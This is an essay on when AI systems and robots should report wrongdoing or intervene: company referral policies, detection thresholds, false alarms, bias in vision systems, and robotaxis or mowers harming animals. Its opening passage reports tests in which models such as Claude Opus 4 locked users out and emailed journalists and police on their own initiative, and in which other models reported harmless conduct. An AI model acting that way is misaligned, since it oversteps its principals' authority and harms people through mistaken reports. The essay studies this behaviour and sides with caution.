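Developers currently tell their models not to contact the authorities on their own initiative. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues accept that an AI could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options, but for now they want Claude to "basically rule out unauthorized whistleblowing as an option". They say Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could have very serious consequences, and society hasn't prepared for AI systems that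 report people. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec likewise barred the assistant from enforcing laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

Models don't always behave as their developers intend. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a command line and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and told it to act boldly. The model often locked the users out or emailed journalists and the police. Later that year Anthropic released Petri, a tool for auditing models, and tested 14 models with it. Some tried to report obviously harmless conduct, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that some families of models reported wrongdoing much more often than others. Models made more reports when prompts urged them to act morally, and fewer when they had harder tasks or other ways to respond.

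These tests used invented documents, mostly about companies, and newer models may behave differently. The tests still support Anthropic's caution. If rewording the prompt can change whether a model calls the police, then whether the police visit a father depends partly on how an engineer worded the robot's instructions.

The companies themselves report people. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post that angered users in 2025, OpenAI said its software sends conversations about plans to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and they may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

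This process did not help, and may have failed, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people there, six of them under 14, according to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic in Ottawa. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its software flagged conversations that described gun violence, but it did not tell the police until after the shooting.

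O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had looked at the account in June and had not found the "credible and imminent planning" required for a referral. OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only when the shooter's name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the first account.

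The old threshold was close to the one that many states set for therapists, who must warn people about imminent threats to identifiable victims. A therapist who had heard the same things might also have legally stayed silent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* also describes the new policy, which goes further than those rules. It will catch some people who are planning violence without saying so, and it will send the police to others who were writing a crime novel or venting.

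Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the families' lawsuits allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, in California, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company refused to give the province the shooter's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. If the families are right, the software and the reviewers worked as they should have, and a looser threshold would not have fixed the problem.

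OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) points out that the company gave no baseline for the figure. It could reflect careful selection or many missed threats, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many conversations the reviewers read and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), which would be much more useful if it included that information.

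### The model or a trained reviewer

A model that reports directly is fast, and it avoids having a reviewer in an office look at footage of a bruised child in his bedroom. Workers have leaked such pictures before. For abuse that has already happened, speed matters less, and a human reviewer has advantages. She can notice that the boy is wearing a judo uniform, which might account for the bruises, and she can explain her decision to an investigator and testify about it. She is also harder to trick than a model, which someone might use to report an enemy by showing it a staged video.

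Human review can also affect whether a court accepts the evidence. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched images in a man's email to known abuse material, but no employee had opened them. A federal appeal court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them, because opening them showed him more than Google had seen. Other appeal courts have ruled differently on such matches. The case for human review is stronger when software flags a bruise or a slap, because it is interpreting a new scene rather than matching a known file.

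Reviewers can act only as independently as their employers allow, as the allegations about Tumbler Ridge illustrate. In 17 states, mandated reporters must report regardless of their organisation's policies, and the same number of states forbid employers to retaliate. Legislators could extend both protections to people who review footage and conversations for AI companies, wherever the companies employ them. A reviewer who concluded that a child was in danger could then report it without her employer's permission.

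If the robot sees only the boy's bruises, it should be kind to him and, if he seems upset, ask whether he is all right, but do nothing more. If it sees his father hit him hard, or the boy says that his father hurts him, it should send that clip or conversation, and nothing else from the house, to a trained reviewer, who decides whether to call the state's hotline. If the father is beating him at that moment, the robot should call 911, as it would in any other emergency, because a reviewer would take too long.

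## How sure a system must be before it acts

A robot that hears a slap, a scream and a man shouting may be hearing a father beat his son, or a film with the volume up. If it calls the police about a film, it sends armed officers to a home where no one is being hurt, but if it waits until it is certain, the father goes on hitting the boy. The robot has to act on a probability, so its maker has to choose how high that probability must be before the robot calls the police.

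### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let B be the harm that an action would avert if the danger is real, and C the harm that the action would do if it is a false alarm. On average, acting averts pB and costs (1 − p)C, so it is better than doing nothing when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C/(B + C).

If a false alarm would do as much harm as the action could avert, the danger has to be more likely than not. If the action could avert 99 times as much harm as a false alarm would do, a probability of 1% is enough. Both harms depend on the action as well as the danger, so each possible response to the same scene has its own threshold. This is an argument for a graded response. Differences in how doctors weigh these harms may also help explain why paediatricians disagree so widely about "reasonable suspicion", since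 a doctor who worries more about needless investigations will want stronger evidence.

The formula needs the real probability, which depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common the danger is among all the scenes the system sees. In an invented example, a detector watches a million homes, and on any given day 1 in 10,000 has a real emergency. The detector catches 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other homes. It therefore finds 95 of the 100 emergencies and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alerts are true. Most alerts are false even though the detector is right about 99.9% of safe homes, because there are 9,999 safe homes for every one with an emergency.

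Say B is 20. Asking "are you all right?" only interrupts someone's evening, so C is 1 and the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, which the alerts pass. Sending armed police to a home where nothing is wrong is much worse, so C is 10 and the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 33%, and the alerts fall far short of it. Over a day, asking averts up to 1,900 units of harm and causes 1,000, while sending police also averts up to 1,900 but causes 10,000.

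An alert from the same detector could justify stronger action in a different setting. If the detector watched frail people who live alone, and 1 in 1,000 of them had an emergency each day, nearly half its alerts would be true. A company that tests its system in a care home and then sells it to families can't assume that the old threshold still works.

Asking also produces evidence. Suppose 80% of people in trouble don't answer, and 10% of people who are fine don't either, perhaps because they are in the shower. Then 76 people in trouble and 100 others stay silent, so the probability of an emergency in a silent home is 43%. That is high enough to send somebody, and a paramedic or a neighbour with a key would do less harm than armed police if the alarm is false. But the other 19 people in trouble do answer, and their answers may be misleading. A woman whose violent partner is standing beside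 her may well say that she is fine.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them or why. If B is large enough, the formula permits almost anything. With B at 10,000 and C at 10, the threshold for sending armed police is 0.1%, so they could burst into nearly a thousand innocent homes for each real emergency. The people in those homes could reasonably say that they did nothing to deserve this, and that a benefit to a stranger doesn't cancel their complaint.

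A defender of the formula can answer that C was too low because it left out the violation of their rights. That helps, but the threshold then comes from a judgement about rights rather than from the arithmetic. It seems better to require a minimum level of evidence for the harshest actions, however large B is. American police, for example, need probable cause to arrest someone, and the standard isn't officially lower for worse crimes.

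The formula also leaves out how errors are spread across households. Suppose half of the 1,000 false alarms in the million homes fall on a tenth of the households. The total is the same, so the formula gives the same answer, but those households get nine times as many false alarms per household as the others.

Finally, the formula compares only acting now with never acting, but a system can often look again first. Looking again is worthwhile if the likely benefit of what the system might learn outweighs the harm the delay might do. It is nearly always worthwhile when armed police are involved, because a minute spent checking a picture can prevent a terrible mistake, but it often isn't when a toddler is near water.

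### The toddler at the pool gate

The toddler is on the lawn, ten metres from the open gate, walking towards it at about a metre a second. Her parents are within earshot but looking the other way. The numbers below are invented too, with her death counted as 1,000.

| Action while she is on the lawn | Harm averted if the danger is real (B) | Harm done if it is not (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
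| Tell the parents | 900 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Shut the gate | 950 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Take hold of her arm | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Call an ambulance | 5 | 20 | 80% |

Grabbing the child's arm adds little benefit, because a warning or a closed gate would usually have been enough, and the potential harm is high, because a robot's grip could hurt her. Calling an ambulance would do almost nothing for her while she is still on the grass.

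The robot should therefore speak at once, which is all the duty of easy rescue requires. It can say "The pool gate is open and she's walking towards it" without predicting that she will fall in. That statement is true even if she turns back, so the parents would hardly regard it as a false alarm. Watching for another three seconds would use up nearly a third of the time left, and could at most avoid one unnecessary sentence.

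If nobody turns round, the robot should go to the gate and shut it. If she gets through first, the danger is more likely and the milder responses have failed, so it is reasonable for the robot to take her arm if it can do so safely. If she falls in, the robot should shout and call an ambulance immediately.

The 0.1% threshold is too low in practice. A robot that followed it could warn the parents hundreds of times for every real danger, and they would stop listening long before a real one came. The maker has to count this lost attention as part of C. If that raises C to 20, the threshold is about 2%, which still allows the robot to speak when a small child is walking towards an open pool gate with no adult watching.

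### What models notice without being asked

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models*, tested whether models can spot this kind of danger when nobody asks about it. They gave models the role of a reminder assistant and showed them everyday scenes in which someone was heading for an accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best, identified the risk from images 71% of the time. Over 16 attempts at each image scene, it missed the risk at least once in 45% of the scenes. The researchers then returned to the cases that Gemini and a much weaker model had missed, gave the models the relevant safety rule and asked whether anyone was breaking it. With that prompt, the models caught most of these risks, so they could usually recognise the danger but didn't reliably look for it.

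None of those scenes was safe, so the test couldn't show how often the models would raise false alarms. In *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, Choi, Lee and Song (2025) tested this with pairs of similar pictures, such as a person who needs CPR and a training session on a mannequin. They asked 17 models whether each scene looked dangerous or safe. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the emergencies but also called 31% to 96% of the safe scenes dangerous, and all 17 got the same seven safe scenes wrong. When the researchers told four of the models to answer "dangerous" only if there was a clear and immediate risk, those models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies.

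In most of these errors, the models identified the objects correctly but misjudged the situation. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) similarly traces false alarms on construction sites to objects that usually appear together. A model that makes this error might raise the alarm at any picture of a toddler and a pool, even one where her father is holding her in the water.

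The best comparison between asking models about danger and not asking comes from sports videos. *From Sports to Safety* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,440 clips that ended in accidents and 448 that didn't. The researchers stopped each accident clip at the first visible sign of trouble and each safe clip at its most vigorous moment. They then either asked the models whether there was any danger or asked them to describe the scene and what mattered most in it.

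When asked directly about danger, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 flagged it in 88% of the accident clips and 88% of the safe ones, so its answer did not help distinguish them. With the neutral question, it flagged danger in 59% of the accident clips and 13% of the safe ones. GPT-5's false alarms also rose, from 28% with the neutral question to 59% with the direct one. An engineer who wants a careful robot might program it to query its model every few seconds about whether anything looks dangerous. These results suggest that doing so could make the robot's warnings much less informative.

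Even if a system only asks "are you all right?", it would raise far too many false alarms when the danger is rare. In the million hypothetical homes, Doubao's rates would produce 59 true alerts a day and about 130,000 false ones. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold, to about 0.12%, to justify even asking the question. The real rate would probably be lower, since a living room is usually calmer than a football match, but that is no reason to assume it would be a hundred times lower.

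Home scenes seem easier than some others. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models, watching 740 videos as they unfolded, would warn only if an accident was coming. In the home and surveillance clips, Claude Opus 4.7's first warning came at a useful time in 56.2% of the dangerous scenes, and it raised a false alarm in 22.7% of the safe ones. In driving clips the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%, perhaps because ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a crash. Across all the dangerous videos, no model's first warning was both well timed and about the right hazard more than 20% of the time. Models that caught more dangers also tended to raise more false alarms.

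A correct warning can still come too late. In one of Zhao and colleagues' clips, a baby starts to climb the rail of a crib and falls about eight seconds later. Of the first warnings across the whole test that came after the danger was visible and before the accident, half came less than 1.7 seconds before the accident, which gives a parent on a terrace little time to act.

Newer models have the same difficulty. In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (October 2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-6, Gemini and Claude a general role without naming any event to watch for. The test covered all kinds of help, so it doesn't measure hazard detection alone. The models made between 0.8 and 1.5 unneeded remarks a minute. They took 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, which is too slow for the toddler, who would reach the gate in ten.

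Yang and colleagues also built a system in which a small model decides when to speak and a larger one decides what to say. It responded in about 1.1 seconds and made 0.18 unnecessary remarks a minute. In 20 warning scenes with a small robot, its timing was off by 1.3 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for Gemini 3, 4.1 for GPT-6 Astra and 21.4 for Claude Fable 5. This looks like the right design for the pool, since a large model that takes 20 seconds to respond is no use there. But 0.18 a minute is about 11 interruptions an hour, which few families would tolerate.

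There is less reason to trust robots with physical responses. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three robot-control models on videos of developing hazards and found that their first movement was mostly towards the danger. That would be right for a robot rescuing a child, but much of the models' internal reaction came from changes in the picture, whether or not anything harmful was happening. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (2026), three models scored little better than chance at judging how much danger people were in from being close to a robot. For now, a robot that is unsure should speak and let the parents grab the child.

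### Two false alarms that reached the police

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in *The New York Times* in 2022 and called him Mark, wrote that he lost his email, phone number and years of family photographs. The police got a warrant for everything in his account and concluded that no crime had occurred. The detective had been unable to reach Mark because his phone and email no longer worked.

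A human reviewer at Google confirmed the software's judgement but had only the pictures to go on, and the company later said that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness. It also pointed to an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably an innocent family moment. Google's handling of the appeal was a worse failure. Mark explained about the doctor, which gave the company an easy chance to look again, but it turned him down. It still refused to restore his account after the police had cleared him.

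Google had a legal duty to report apparent abuse material, but permanently closing the account was a separate action with its own threshold of certainty. A company could report the pictures and suspend sharing while it waits for an answer, without deleting someone's correspondence.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, police responded to a false gun alert even though human reviewers had already cancelled it. The school district uses Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025 it flagged Taki Allen, a student sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer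 arrived at 7:23. Griffin (2025) reported that police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found only an empty Doritos bag.

According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education found that fifteen people had received the alert. The inspector general also found that the principal opened it as a text message and enlarged the picture of Allen's hand, which can make a user miss the cancellation message. The company attributed the alert to the light on the bag, while the inspector general said the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

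The reviewers reached the right answer in two minutes, but the district had already sent the unchecked picture to people who had no part in checking it. The district says these notifications are only "for awareness purposes", but a principal who receives a picture of a possible gunman will naturally want to act on it. Griffin notes that Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its alerts only to security staff, which is a better arrangement. Baltimore County mostly promised reminders and more training. The inspector general couldn't confirm that the earlier training had taken place, because nobody produced attendance records.

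Fewer than 1% of the district's thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. The simple formula might still justify sending officers to every one, because a school shooting is easily more than 99 times as bad as a frightened student. The formula is wrong here because it leaves out the two-minute check, which removes most of the false alarms with little delay. People using it may also underestimate C, the harm of a false alarm, by counting only one bad evening. Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him, and officers who point guns at a teenager may shoot him.

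### Errors that fall on some people more than others

The inspector general concluded that Omnilert showed no bias, because it analyses objects and doesn't consider race or gender. But software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes about some groups, for example if it recognises dark hands less accurately in poor light. The district could check by counting false alerts by group, and its thousands of alerts should be enough to start. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students, which no test of the software could show.

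The harm of a false alarm also varies from person to person. Frank Edwards and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Black men in the United States are about 2.5 times as likely as white men to be killed by police over their lifetimes. A threshold based on the average harm of an armed visit will be too low for students like Allen. Since nobody would want a separate threshold for each race, the district should set a single threshold based on the harm to those most at risk from such a visit.

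There is good evidence that vision systems can make more errors about people with darker skin. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The companies greatly reduced these gaps after the study, so public testing can lead to improvements. But guessing gender is a different task from recognising danger, and the tests of hazard detection described above don't compare results by skin colour or disability.

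For disabled people, the danger is often that the system was trained on too few examples of people like them. Jutta Treviranus, who directs a centre for inclusive design in Toronto, tested software for self-driving cars in a simulated crossing with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The software drove on and would have hit her. After its developers trained it on more pictures of people in wheelchairs, it did the same with greater confidence, presumably because it had learned that wheelchairs travel forwards. A threshold doesn't protect someone if the system's estimate of p is badly wrong for that person.

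A system can also misread a scene for cultural reasons. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, showed nine models 77 pictures of fires and asked which cultural event each one showed. Every model recognised at least 60% of the pictures of Burning Man, an American festival, but none recognised more than about 14% of those of Sadeh, an Iranian one. Some models also mistook real emergencies for festivals, and one identified a wildfire as Guy Fawkes Night. However, only ten of the pictures showed emergencies, and the wording of the question implied that every picture showed a festival. A home robot looking for danger might make the opposite mistake and report an Iranian family's bonfire to the fire brigade.

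Raising the threshold for a group that gets too many false alarms is a poor solution, because the system would then miss more of that group's real emergencies. Smart glasses that look for signs of a stroke will keep flagging a man whose face has drooped for years because of nerve damage. If they ignored every face like his, they would also miss a real stroke in him. The glasses can instead suggest that the wearer ask whether he is all right, and he can explain the droop in a sentence.

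## Animals as bystanders

A robot can weigh the harm of acting against the harm of doing nothing only if its maker has decided whose harm counts. Instead of the toddler, the animal in the pool might be the owner's elderly dog, a stray cat, a duckling or a rat. The water is well below the rim, so the animal can't climb out and will drown when it tires. The laundry robot could save it in half a minute by sliding a plank into the water.

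### Four reasons to help an animal

People might want the robot to help an animal because it can suffer, because somebody owns it, because its species is in decline, or because other people care about it. The robot would favour different animals depending on which of these reasons it acted on.

| Reason to help | Owner's dog | Stray cat | Duckling | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
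| Somebody owns it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Its species is in decline | No | No, and cats kill wild birds | Only for some species | No, and rats threaten rarer animals |
| People care about it | Very much | Somewhat | Very much, if they see it | Hardly, and many want it dead |

In *AI Ethics: The Case for Including Animals* (2022), Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argue that AI ethics has largely ignored animals, although self-driving cars, drones and farm machines already affect them. They hold that similar interests deserve equal consideration in any species. By this principle, a rat's distress in water matters as much as similar distress in a dog, though the rat needn't be treated like a person, since it has no use for privacy.

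Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that animals count, but less than people do, because their mental lives are less sophisticated. The German commission on automated driving also ranked animals below people. Under its seventh rule, makers must program cars to accept damage to "animals or property" if this prevents injury to a person.

These views often lead to the same action. If a car can miss a dog only by swerving into a cyclist, Singer and Tse could save the cyclist too, because she has more to lose. Kagan's discount doesn't change what to do about the rat in the pool, since its drowning would outweigh a half-minute delay to the laundry even if it counted for only a tenth as much. The disagreement matters more for closer choices, such as whether every robotaxi should drive more slowly at dusk, when animals are about, if this would slightly delay thousands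 of riders.

The owner's interest and public feeling are poor substitutes for the animal's own interest as reasons to rescue it. If an owner is tired of paying the vet and tells a robot to leave his drowning dog in the water, his interest no longer favours a rescue, but the dog will still drown without one. Public feeling depends on who is watching. Both can add to the case for a rescue, because a dog's death also hurts the family that loves it.

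Because rats spread disease, the owner may be justified in calling a pest controller, but that doesn't justify giving this rat a slow death when a quick one is available. English law makes a similar distinction. Since July 2024, members of the public in England may not catch rodents with glue traps, though they may still kill them with spring traps.

A robot that runs on a language model may pick up a ranking of animals from human writing. *Speciesism in AI* (2025), by Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues, used 1,003 statements to test whether models recognised and condemned discrimination by species. The models usually recognised it but rarely condemned it. They often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. When they had to choose, they saved one human over several animals more often than people did. But they showed no preference when the human and the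 animal were described as equally capable, so they seemed to be weighing mental capacity.

*What Do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (2025), by Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues, similarly found that the risk of harm in models' answers varied with the kind of animal. Both tests used text, so they don't show whether a robot would notice a rat in a pool. But they suggest that a robot relying only on its training might help the dog and ignore the rat, without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

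### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market, a shop in San Francisco's Mission District, and visited the bars nearby. On 27 October 2025, at about 11:40 p.m., a Waymo stopped outside to pick up passengers. According to Waymo's account to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the cat came off the pavement while they were boarding and sat partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched and seemed to reach for him. He moved further under the car, she stepped back onto the pavement, and the car left at about 5 mph. Its rear right tyre ran over him, and he died soon afterwards.

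The company's first public statement was much shorter. It said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". Mission Local (2025) reported that the shop's security video, which came out in December, showed the cat underneath for about 25 seconds before the car moved. Waymo said it had left the woman out because it didn't want to suggest that she was to blame. That reason is kind, but it doesn't explain why the company also left out the time the cat spent at the front of the car. Waymo had given the regulator the fuller account in November, before the video came out.

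The woman was Meg Brigman, who had petted KitKat in a bar 20 minutes earlier. She told The New York Times (*How Kit Kat Was Killed*, 2025) that she didn't know whether to hit one of the cameras or scream, and that she froze as the car pulled away close to her.

Waymo confirmed to the newspaper that its cars have no sensors underneath. Joe Eskenazi, Mission Local's managing editor, told KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat* that sensors there would quickly get too dirty to work. But the cat had first sat where the car's cameras could see him, and Waymo's description of his movements matches the shop's video. The match doesn't prove that the software recognised a cat at the time, since people at the company may have identified him later from the recording.

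Missy Cummings, the former safety adviser, thinks the car lacked "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. She told Mission Local that self-driving cars have no memory. This is probably too sweeping, because the software commonly tracks a pedestrian who passes behind a parked van. A similar rule could have saved KitKat, even without a sensor under the car. If an animal goes under a stationary car and doesn't come out, the software should assume it is still there. Under that rule, the car could have stayed where it was and asked a remote worker for help, or asked the passengers, who hadn't yet fastened their seatbelts, to look.

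Even someone who gives cats no moral weight has a reason to want this rule, because a toddler can crawl under a car after a ball. The Cruise robotaxi dragged the woman after its software failed to register that she was underneath it.

Brigman believes that a human driver who saw her kneeling and peering under the car would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automotive technology, told The New York Times that the Waymo probably couldn't recognise her behaviour as a sign of a problem. A driver checking his phone for the next address might have missed her too, but she could have knocked on his window and told him about the cat. The car's lack of a way for bystanders to alert it was a bigger problem than its failure to see the cat.

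### How a passer-by can stop a machine

Waymo's passengers can reach a person by tapping a button on the screen or in the app. People outside have to scan a QR code, which opens a web page with contact details. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the code is on the driver's side door. KitKat's car was at the right-hand kerb, so that door faced the traffic, and Brigman would have had to walk into the road to scan it. The FAQs' other suggestions for witnesses, such as emailing the insurance team or filling in a collision form, apply only after a collision.

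Residents can also call a phone line and work through a menu to have a Waymo moved from a driveway, according to San José Spotlight's *Fact Brief*. California's new rules give emergency crews much more, including access to a manual override, and the California DMV mentions no equivalent for the public. Even the crews' phone line, which must be answered within 30 seconds, might have been too slow to save KitKat.

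A passer-by therefore needs a way to get help from the car itself, which could have a button at each corner that holds it still for half a minute and connects the person to a remote worker. Waymo told customers in 2024 that its cars might speak to bystanders through an external speaker, so part of the equipment already exists. The software could also treat a shout of "stop", or a person kneeling by a wheel, as evidence that something is wrong. The car could then stay put while somebody checks, without having to obey strangers in general.

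People could abuse a stop button, but one that works only when a car is already standing at the kerb would add little to what they can do now. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* describes two men who kept a Waymo from moving in San Francisco in September 2024 by standing in front of it while they demanded a passenger's phone number. A button that stopped any car in traffic would make this easier. The kerbside button should leave the doors locked and let the remote worker release the car early. At present, the surest way for a bystander to stop a robotaxi is to stand in front of it. Brigman wondered afterwards whether she should have done so, and her partner told her it would have been far too risky.

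### A dog in San Francisco and a duck in Austin

Passengers can have trouble stopping the car too. On 30 November 2025 a Waymo travelling at 20 mph hit a small dog in San Francisco's Western Addition. A father riding with his wife and children wrote on Reddit that the dog had been rolling about in the street. According to his account in KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, his children cried, his wife screamed, and he tapped a screen that showed something like "Thank you" but couldn't find a way to stop the car, which drove on for several blocks. He called the company from home. The dog's owners reportedly had it put down because of its injuries.

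Waymo's app lets riders pull the car over, but a control that a frightened parent can't find in a few seconds is of little use in an emergency. A large physical button marked "stop" would have served him better. He wasn't sure that a human driver would have avoided hitting the dog, but he was sure that one would have reacted to a bump and a car full of screaming people. He suggested that the car should check on its passengers when it detects screams. This seems a good idea, since a false alarm would only lead the car to ask an unnecessary question through the speaker.

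The federal record of the crash, which Platform Aeronaut also reproduces, lists injuries as "Property Damage. No Injured Reported", although the narrative describes the animal as hurt. The form has categories for injured people and damaged property, and the dog was recorded as property. KQED reports that Waymo offered to help with the vet's bills and to pay for adopting a new pet, which compensates the owners fairly well but does nothing for the dog.

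On 31 March 2026, an Avride self-driving car killed a duck near Mueller Lake Park in Austin, Texas. She had a nest of eggs in a flower pot and was often seen outside a local bar, where people brought her food and water. FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck* quotes a barman who called her "a local legend". A witness said that the car had run a stop sign and did not slow for the duck or stop afterwards. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Avride said its data showed proper stops at every sign. Neighbours put the eggs in an incubator.

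The car killed the duck even though it had a human safety operator on board, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1678* notes. Avride paused testing around the lake and later removed nearby streets from its operating area. This is a simple and effective way to protect these ducks, but it doesn't help animals without admirers, such as a duck on a pond that nobody visits.

### How many animals human drivers kill

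Human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, according to The New York Times. Scott Loss and colleagues estimated in 2014 that vehicles kill 89 million to 340 million birds a year across the United States. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost from the *Daily Mail*, cites federal data in which Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals between July 2025 and July 2026, six of them with domestic animals.

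These numbers don't show which kind of driver is safer for animals. A proper comparison would need the miles each drove on similar streets, and human drivers rarely report running over a cat. Waymo's count is probably incomplete too, since a car may not detect hitting a rat or a sparrow. But nine crashes among thousands of cars don't support the idea that robotaxis are unusually deadly.

Some of the crashes also look hard to avoid. In June 2026 a dog ran out between two parked cars in San Francisco, and by Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut, the robotaxi slowed and steered away before the dog hit its front corner. A month earlier, a Waymo in Los Angeles slowed for an animal that ran into its lane but still hit it. If these accounts are right, the cars recognise some animals and brake for them. KitKat's death is stronger grounds for complaint than either crash because the car was stationary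 and had 25 seconds to react.

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla competes with Waymo, called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" in October 2026. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars 'pet destroyers'* (Price, 2026) describes a planned Tesla update for detecting animals in the dark. Musk gave no data on how well it works, and Tesla had also reported a collision with an animal, from a smaller fleet than Waymo's. Still, competition over pet safety could make both companies' cars safer for animals. If the software learns to brake for small moving things generally, some of the benefit might reach animals that neither company would mention in its advertising.

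### Hedgehogs and robot lawnmowers

Conservation strengthens the case for care most when the animal is a hedgehog. Hedgehogs are declining in several western European countries, and they increasingly live around people's gardens. They are active at night, when some owners run their robot mowers. When something approaches, a hedgehog often stays where it is and curls up, which gives it little protection from a mower's blade.

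*Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2021) tested 18 models of mower on hedgehogs that had died in rescue centres. The 216 tests covered four sizes of hedgehog in three positions. Every mower that detected a hedgehog, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, did so by touching it. None detected the smallest hedgehogs, which weighed under 200 grams. Some models only nudged the body and turned away, but others cut off legs or disembowelled the animal, and one partly decapitated it. The smallest hedgehogs sometimes escaped visible damage because the blades passed over them, but the researchers had set the mowers to their highest cut, so the damage might be worse at an ordinary setting.

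*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 19 models on dead hedgehogs, placed in positions based on how live ones had reacted to a disarmed mower. In all but one instance, the mower had to touch the animal to detect it. Smaller hedgehogs were more likely to be harmed, though some models did no harm.

In the first study, mowers with pivoting blades, skid plates or front-wheel drive did less damage, but in the second, none of the technical features clearly changed the risk. So a buyer can't pick a safe mower from its specifications, and somebody has to test each model. Rasmussen and colleagues designed a standard test for this and proposed adding it to the European safety protocol for mowers, which could lead to a label for buyers. Only two manufacturers supplied machines for the study, so the others may need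 pressure.

A ban on running robot mowers at night doesn't depend on the mowers detecting animals. Cologne introduced one in 2024 to protect hedgehogs and other small animals, and other German towns have done the same. The burden on owners is tiny, because they can mow during the day. When a machine can't reliably recognise an animal, keeping the machine away is usually better than relying on its sensors. A night ban does less for animals that are active by day, so safer mowers are still needed.

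### What the law asks of people

British law requires drivers to stop after hitting some animals but not others. Under section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver whose vehicle injures a horse, cow, donkey, mule, sheep, pig, goat or dog must stop and give their details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking. The list is mostly livestock and working animals, which suggests that Parliament was thinking about owners' losses. A British driver would have had to stop for the dog in San Francisco, but not for the cat KitKat, the duck or a hedgehog. Being hit hurts a cat as much as a dog, and its owner misses it as much, so neither suffering nor affection explains why the law treats them differently.

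American cruelty laws are broader in one way. California's penal code defines an animal as "every dumb creature", which includes rats. But the code lets people kill animals that are dangerous to life or property, and its main offence requires malice and intent. Every state makes some cruelty a felony, but these laws mainly target people who abuse or neglect animals, so they rarely apply to a company whose software overlooks a cat. Any duty to keep watching for cats would have to come from safety regulation or from the ordinary rules on carelessness towards other people's property, which don't cover strays.

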